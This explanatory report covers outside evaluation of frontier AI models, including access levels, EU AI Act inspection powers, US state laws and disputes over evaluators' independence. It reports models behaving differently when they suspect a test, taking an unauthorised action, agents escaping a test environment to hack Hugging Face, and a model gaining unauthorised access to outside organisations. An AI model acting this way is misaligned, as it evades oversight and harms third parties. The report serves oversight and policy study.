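Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the filters are switched off. The model may still decline a dangerous question that it could answer, and a tester may mistake the refusal for inability. Companies therefore keep a "helpful-only" version without this training, and Anthropic used one for some tests of biological and chemical weapons risk. Outsiders could test such a version without seeing its weights, which Charnock and colleagues classify as black-box access.

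Makers have good reason to be cautious about giving evaluators a helpful-only model. A malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one could leak the methods that got the most dangerous answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections common in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire and logs of everything the evaluator does. A company could also ask evaluators to work at its offices, as Cybergenetics proposed for its DNA software, although that would limit the tools they could use.

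### When the model notices the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of automated test conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to detecting tests, the model sometimes behaved worse, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising the test.

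Anthropic ran a similar check on Mythos 5.1 in 2026, with about 4,100 simulated investigations. The model speculated about being in a test about as often as earlier models did. This counts only suspicions that the model puts into words, so researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model over several months. The model behaved well and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise. In other cases the model seemed to think its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action, so noticing a test can also make a result look worse. The researchers mostly examined conversations from an early checkpoint, which they had already flagged as concerning, so their findings don't show how often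 this happens in the released version.

Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Flaws in a simulated computer can reveal to a model that it is being tested, so the harness also affects how well evaluators can do this.

### A one-page configuration record

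Reports of AI tests often leave out the settings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. NPR reports that several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes a list of questions about those conditions. A short record published with each result could answer most of these questions.

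Suppose a company called Tarn is about to release its model Tarn 4. A university laboratory tests whether the model can break into 40 practice computer systems, with five attempts at each. In run A, Tarn switches off its filters. In run B, the laboratory uses the version the public will get.

| Field | Public entry | Confidential part | Can a reader interpret the result without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
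| Scoring | 40 systems, five attempts each, success counted per attempt | Solutions to the tasks | No |
| Checkpoint | Tarn 4, saved 3 August, with a checksum | How Tarn trained it | No |
| System prompt | A: none. B: chat app's prompt, version 12 | The text of version 12 | No |
| Reasoning effort | High in both runs; the app's default is medium | None | No |
| Sampling | Tarn's defaults | The exact values | Yes |
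| Tools | Can run code, no internet | None | No |
| Harness | The laboratory's own, version 2.1, two hours per attempt | None | No |
| Context management | Keeps private reasoning, summarises old messages | How Tarn produces the summaries | No |
| Refusal training | Present in both runs | The training examples | No |
| Filters | A: off. B: on | What triggers them | No |
| Routing | A: none. B: 170 of 200 attempts went to an older model, Tarn 3 | The routing rules | No |
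| Access tier | A: evaluator's account. B: ordinary paid account | None | Yes, if the other rows are complete |
| Signs of noticing the test | A: the model mentioned a test in 14 attempts | Full transcripts | Yes, but with less confidence |
| Lapses when | Tarn changes the checkpoint, prompt, filters or routing | None | Yes, until something changes |

In run A, 90 of 200 attempts (45%) succeed. In run B, 12 (6%) succeed. Without the row on filters, the two results seem to contradict each other. Without the row on routing, a reader would credit Tarn 4 with all 12 successes in run B, although in this example nine came from Tarn 3. The scoring row matters because the model broke into 26 of the 40 systems at least once in run A, which a company or critic could report as 65%.

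The record also shows two weaknesses in the test. The 45% is a lower estimate of what the model can do, because refusal training was still in place. Run B may overstate the performance most users will get, because the app normally runs at medium effort.

Almost every field that readers need can be public, because they need to know which setting the laboratory used, not how Tarn built it. A rival learns little from hearing that Tarn summarises old messages, which several companies do, but could learn a good deal from the method. For filters, security is the stronger reason for secrecy. Publishing what triggers a filter would help people get past it, whereas publishing a catheter's pulse width doesn't help anyone attack a patient.

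The laboratory would need more information than the public. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators of a deployed model should receive at least the system prompt and a list of the model's tools and permissions. Their next level adds sampling values, and the fullest adds the detailed design of the company's own harness. Whether a regulator could demand the information in the confidential column is a question of law.

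The last row follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse when those conditions change. An AI company can replace a system prompt or adjust a filter in an afternoon without changing the product's name, so a result may stop applying to the product within days of publication.

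## What regulators can demand from AI developers

If Tarn, the invented company in the configuration record, sold its model in the European Union, officials there could demand nearly all the details the company keeps confidential. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a developer for documents and, if those aren't enough, for access to the model. American regulators have much weaker powers. California and New York mainly require developers to publish accounts of their own safety work, and the federal government reviews some models under an unpublished voluntary framework.

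### The file that every provider keeps

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market is its provider. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind the main chatbots. Article 53 gives providers of these models four duties:

- keep technical documentation up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
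- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model

The documentation is meant to help other companies build on the model and help the provider meet its obligations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An annex to the Act lists the documentation's contents, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the main design choices in training, and the data and computing power used. Like the FDA's list for medical devices, the annex doesn't mention most settings by name, so a provider could complete the documentation without giving its system prompt or sampling values.

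Providers may protect their trade secrets when they write documentation for companies that build on their models. They can't withhold required information from the AI Office for that reason, but the Office must keep what it receives confidential. Providers file documents through the EU SEND platform, which the European Commission says ensures confidentiality.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

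Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough or used widely enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is included unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider's technical file must cover its evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, how the software components fit together, which could include the harness and the routing.

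It is less clear whether the Act obliges providers to use outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says it does for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, contains a more explicit commitment.

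### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

Independent experts drafted the Code to help providers comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the law, which is a strong reason to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta declined in 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The safety chapter, published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

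The first draft of the Code asked signatories to ensure enough independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, The Decoder reported. Industry bodies objected, and by the third draft they were calling the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final Code kept the external assessments but exempts a company that can show its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or that has made reasonable efforts and can't find qualified evaluators.

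The second exemption makes sense because few people can do these evaluations. But a company that offers poor terms or little time will also find fewer evaluators, so the AI Office has to judge whether the company made reasonable efforts to find them.

Evaluators who take part should get adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Code's examples of such access, which include the model's internal signals, its private reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, which corresponds to run A in the Tarn example. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A company could therefore supply less than the examples suggest and argue that it was enough for the evaluation.

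Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report on the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public may get a summary. The Code lets the company cut passages from the summary if they would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but commercial sensitivity does not justify cuts to the AI Office's copy.

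### Requests for information and evaluations

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission could use this power to request a system prompt or a filter's triggers if they affected safety, even though providers don't have to include them in the standard documentation.

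If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert by simple majority. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. It may also talk to the company about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access.

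*Article 92* (Future of Life Institute) allows the Commission access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, or through other technical means "including source code". An API alone would give the Commission black-box access, much like any paying customer's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how much further the Commission can go.

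### What the Commission can ask to see

Regulation 2026/1755 names several forms of access. In the Tarn example, each would answer a different question about the configuration.

| Form of access | What it could show about Tarn 4 |
|---|---|
| API | How the model responds in the configuration that Tarn supplies |
| Source code | How Tarn's software summarises old messages and chooses when to use Tarn 3 |
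| Weights | Whether this is the checkpoint saved on 3 August |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which filters and routing stand between the user and the model |
| System state, to inspect and change | The system prompt, what the model has in memory, and what happens if the evaluator alters them |
| Everything that employees can use | Logs, internal tools and a helpful-only version, if Tarn has one |

The Commission can request more than staff-level access, because the access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, so it can't simply order Tarn to give access to everything.

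The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A low limit on requests per hour could do this, and the Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity in advance. A filter that sends biology questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does for Claude Fable 5.1, could also do this, because the evaluator would be measuring the wrong model. The words "or other" might extend the rule to restrictive contract terms, although no court has yet ruled on that.

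The Commission may require Tarn to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If Tarn could read the test questions, it could adjust its model to pass them or learn which weaknesses officials were investigating. Volkswagen used software that recognised emissions tests to make its cars pass them. Even with the logs off, Tarn would know that testing was under way because it would have set up the access.

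Logs also protect the company, because without its own records Tarn might not notice if an intruder used an evaluator's account to copy the weights. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep equivalent records. The draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text includes only "disable", so a company can presumably leave its logging system in place and turn it back on afterwards.

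### Choosing the experts

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. Most panel members work in academia, and all have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the Commission.

When judging whether experts are independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with an AI company. It must also consider their contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A laboratory's recent work for OpenAI could therefore weigh against it even in an evaluation of Anthropic. The Commission must also consider its own previous appointments of the expert, presumably because an expert could come to depend on it for work.

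The Commission weighs these factors, and none automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict rule could exclude many of the people best able to test frontier models, because much of the experience in this work comes from working with developers. Accredited reviewers of American medical devices face a stricter rule against financial ties, but they have a much larger industry to draw on.

A company can object in writing if it thinks an expert isn't qualified or independent, but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Draeger had more influence over the choice of expert in the New Jersey breath-test case.

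The experts must keep what they learn secret. They are also bound by the professional secrecy rule in the EU's founding treaty, which continues to apply after their work ends. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The experts may collect only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

The regulation is less strict about later jobs. If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the law, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read confidential documents in the case file. For three years after the investigation, those advisers must report any job they take with the company or its competitors and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The regulation sets no such period for the Commission's own experts, who may have seen the weights, although their duty of secrecy still applies if they join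 a competitor.

### Keeping the secrets, and fining the provider

Article 78 requires officials and everyone else involved in enforcement to protect trade secrets, including source code. It allows narrow exceptions drawn from the EU's trade-secret directive, such as for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a non-confidential version of each document and describe each passage it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Before disclosing information over a company's objection, the Commission must give the company at least a week's notice, which leaves time to go to court.

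These descriptions would be more useful than the rows of stamps in the FDA's dialysis file, but the regulation gives them to the parties in a case, not to the public. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluation results. A researcher might never learn which configuration the Commission tested or what it found.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Refusing access to the model and giving misleading answers are both grounds for a fine.

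### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office as very cooperative up to that point.

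TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright and training data questions. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. With its requests, the Commission sent guidance on how to run an external evaluation. Virkkunen said the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a high level of expertise and enough time.

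Two sets of incidents over the summer made these questions more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin's outlet had not verified the report.

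On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

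The companies' replies reached the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission has therefore given no public sign that it has used its new right of access on either company's models.

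### Are models under test covered?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that is still testing a model internally can therefore argue that the Commission has no right to ask about it.

A Commission official answered that the AI Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But it applies only to providers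 of general-purpose models, so a company that has never released the model in question could argue that the article doesn't apply to it.

The outcome will affect evaluators because companies often run their most revealing tests before release, on models with the safeguards off. If the exemption fully covers those tests, the Commission could demand access to a product on sale but not to the stronger model still in the laboratory. On the official's reading, the Commission could step in only after a model had escaped.

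The AI Office also has limited staff, and a right to inspect source code is of little use without people who can read it. According to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

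### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

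SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a company can comply by reporting that they took little part. The law also gives the state no power to test a model or demand its settings. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 is more likely than the AI Act to bring unreleased models to officials' attention, but officials see only the company's own summary.

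Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader could then see, for example, that a report left out a filter's triggers for security reasons. Nobody outside the company would routinely check whether the reason was good, although the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

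New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. State law is still changing. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and California has taken up independent assessors in separate legislation.

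### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but largely left out smaller companies and developers of open models.

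More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which know what the government will look for while their competitors have to guess. The other disclosure disputes in medicine, transport and the courts have mostly been about a maker's secrets, whereas this one is about the government withholding its own rules for examining those secrets.

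The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. The government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages disclosed little beyond the names of two officials involved. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, said in September that the lawsuit would continue.

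The exemption that protected Boeing's files covers information that companies give to the government, so it would not be enough to justify keeping this framework secret. An agency can also claim exemptions for internal deliberations and national security. Protect Democracy could make a stronger "secret law" argument than FlyersRights did, since officials wrote the framework and intend to apply it to several companies. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not binding.

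There is a good reason to keep the framework's exact test questions confidential, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding which models qualify for review, what access reviewers get or how long they have. The European car rules are public, even though they let authorities keep their test conditions unpredictable.

On 29 September 2026, the White House also announced an accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could refuse to show its auditor a particular setting without breaking the law.

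### Sale without approval

The main difference from device law is that an AI developer generally doesn't need a regulator's permission before it sells a model.

| | High-risk device, United States | Model with systemic risk, EU | Frontier model, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | FDA must approve it | Provider notifies the Commission and prepares its file; no approval | Developer publishes a report; no approval |
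| What the regulator can see | The application, plus anything else it asks for | The file, further answers, then the model itself | Published reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| Can it test the product? | It can ask for samples | Yes, including with internal access | SB 53 gives it no such power |
| Strongest sanction | Refusing or withdrawing approval | A fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall | A civil penalty |

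The Commission can demand deeper access to an AI model than the FDA usually seeks for a device, since the FDA can approve a device without reading its source code. But the FDA gets its evidence before the first sale, when the maker has the most reason to cooperate. Sequoia's willingness to share its voting-machine code likewise seemed to depend on whether it could lose sales by refusing.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the law. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model would be hard once people had downloaded its weights, whereas the FDA can stop an unapproved catheter from reaching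 any hospital.

Approval before sale would also be harder to design for AI, because companies can change prompts and filters quickly. If every change needed approval, companies might delay safety fixes, but if no changes were reviewed, the approved configuration would soon be out of use. A regulator could specify which changes need a new review, but none of the AI laws described here has such a rule.

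### Industry's objections

Companies have objected most strongly to compulsory outside assessment before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because a company's own staff know their systems best. That is a fair argument against relying on outsiders alone, but it doesn't show that internal testing is enough, and the Forum accepts that outside assessors offer independent methods and specialist knowledge. Boeing's engineers knew MCAS better than any regulator, yet Boeing failed to tell the FAA's training staff how far the system had expanded.

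interface, a European technology-policy think tank, defends compulsory assessment by comparing AI models with syringes and boilers, which European product-safety law already subjects to outside checks. The comparison supports the principle but doesn't settle the practical objections. Assessors of boilers have established standards and long experience, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure and how. Rules that demanded a full assessment from a small pool of evaluators could delay releases or produce hurried reports.

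Some American objections are political. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Virkkunen says Chinese companies received requests too. The rules also apply to European developers whose models are capable enough.

Security is a harder problem, because a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights would be valuable to competitors and hostile governments, and each additional person with access gives thieves another way in. The implementing regulation requires experts to have security protocols, but doesn't oblige them to work on the company's premises or forbid them to hold copies of the weights. The Commission could reduce the risk by adding these conditions to each access decision, and by asking for the weights only when it can't answer its question through other forms of access.

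## What AI companies let outside evaluators see and publish

Outsiders can test an unreleased frontier model only if the company agrees, unless a court or the European Commission orders access. The company decides who gets access, to which configuration and for how long. It may also want a say in what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared losing trade secrets.

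### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, are government bodies that test frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was one of the first companies to sign up. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies several versions of their filters, with details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses. Testers can use that information to target likely gaps. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found problems that developers fixed before release.

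OpenAI also gave UK AISI models with the cyber filters switched off, the equivalent of run A in the Tarn example. UK AISI ran them on a practice network and left internet access on so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI later listed this work among several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber tests. Such incidents give companies another reason to be careful about who gets a model without safeguards.

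METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that has gradually moved from testing models to reading company documents. For a pilot review in 2025, it received internal Anthropic documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses whether the model might secretly work against the company's interests (METR, 2026). For another review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated with a later METR study of what AI agents could do unnoticed inside the companies. A tester worked inside Anthropic for that study,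 according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, had much less to work with when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually need more than three weeks to design new methods or repeat failed tests.

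Evaluators were still short of time in 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days, NPR reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

### Three levels of access

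Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that companies and evaluators could use to describe what they have agreed. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company explains | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the private reasoning, switch filters on and off | System prompt, tools, safeguards and how well they work, yes-or-no statements about internal results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
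| AL2 | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, change the sampling, see the probability of each piece of text | Sampling values, tool settings, how the company ran its own tests | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal signals, test the filters separately | Contents of the training data, harness design, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | A release decision that depends on the result |

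AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. Charnock and colleagues believe the EU's Code requires at least AL1 and that companies could provide AL2 today. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried the deepest model access in AL3 on a model with private weights.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the full training data could still miss a hidden trigger that inspecting the model's internal signals would reveal. Hundreds of pages of documentation would be of little use to an evaluator who had only a week.

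Even modest access can reveal secrets, because researchers can sometimes work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities in the second row. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, far less than AL1. A few, mainly at the government institutes, saw private reasoning or internal documents. Evaluators seldom examined how a company decides that a model is safe, whether its staff can raise concerns, or how its safeguards work across a whole product. Companies also updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. The contracts were typically confidential and written for one job, so readers of an evaluation couldn't tell what the evaluators had agreed to.

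Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They put METR's 2025 review of Anthropic at this level, which they call the peak of current practice. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

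### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

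If the investigators had kept to the original two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They got the missing material because they noticed the gaps. Reuters gives no reason for the gaps, which may have been an oversight.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

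The investigators' restraint may have been sensible, since a harsher report could have meant no outside review of the next incident. But readers can't allow for it, because softened wording isn't visible the way a redaction is. A promise of editorial independence wouldn't remove the pressure to hold back, since OpenAI would still choose whom to invite next time.

METR has acknowledged a similar incentive. According to NPR, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Independent funding helps with part of this problem. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments, which can pay for staff and computing, but its access to unreleased models still depends on the companies.

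### The evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders whose staff work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that its evaluators would get "employee-like access". Six days after Amodei's pledge, researchers and evaluators set out what they would need in a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had more than 100 signatures at first and more than 200 by mid-October. The signatories ask for:

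- Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control, are not owned or governed by an AI company, do no other significant business with the company they assess, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
- Openness about methods, findings, access and contract terms, with an unfiltered line to the company's board.
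- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when findings are unflattering.
- The same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The signatories accept that companies may redact some material, within a time limit, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. The intellectual property exception is the most open to abuse. A company that defined intellectual property broadly could let evaluators publish their conclusions but remove much of the evidence.

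Anthropic announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

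### The fight over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations, two sources told Reuters. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

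Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

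Both replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its talks and confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's reply rules out a veto on the whole report but not control over individual passages. Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind AI companies already use. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

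Like device makers, the companies also feared that evaluators' staff would carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several companies could do so unintentionally. Thieves target evaluators as well. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

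Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion. One would have company employees watch embedded teams as they work. This might deter theft, but it would also make it harder for a worried employee to speak frankly, which is the purpose of the one-on-one conversations requested in the public letter. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets better, but few people can do this work, and an evaluator who sees several companies can notice when one is unusually careless.

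Anthropic and METR agreed on a less restrictive arrangement. The rest of METR can't see the embedded team's material, not even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR as a whole can still work with other companies.

### What the companies have agreed since October

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

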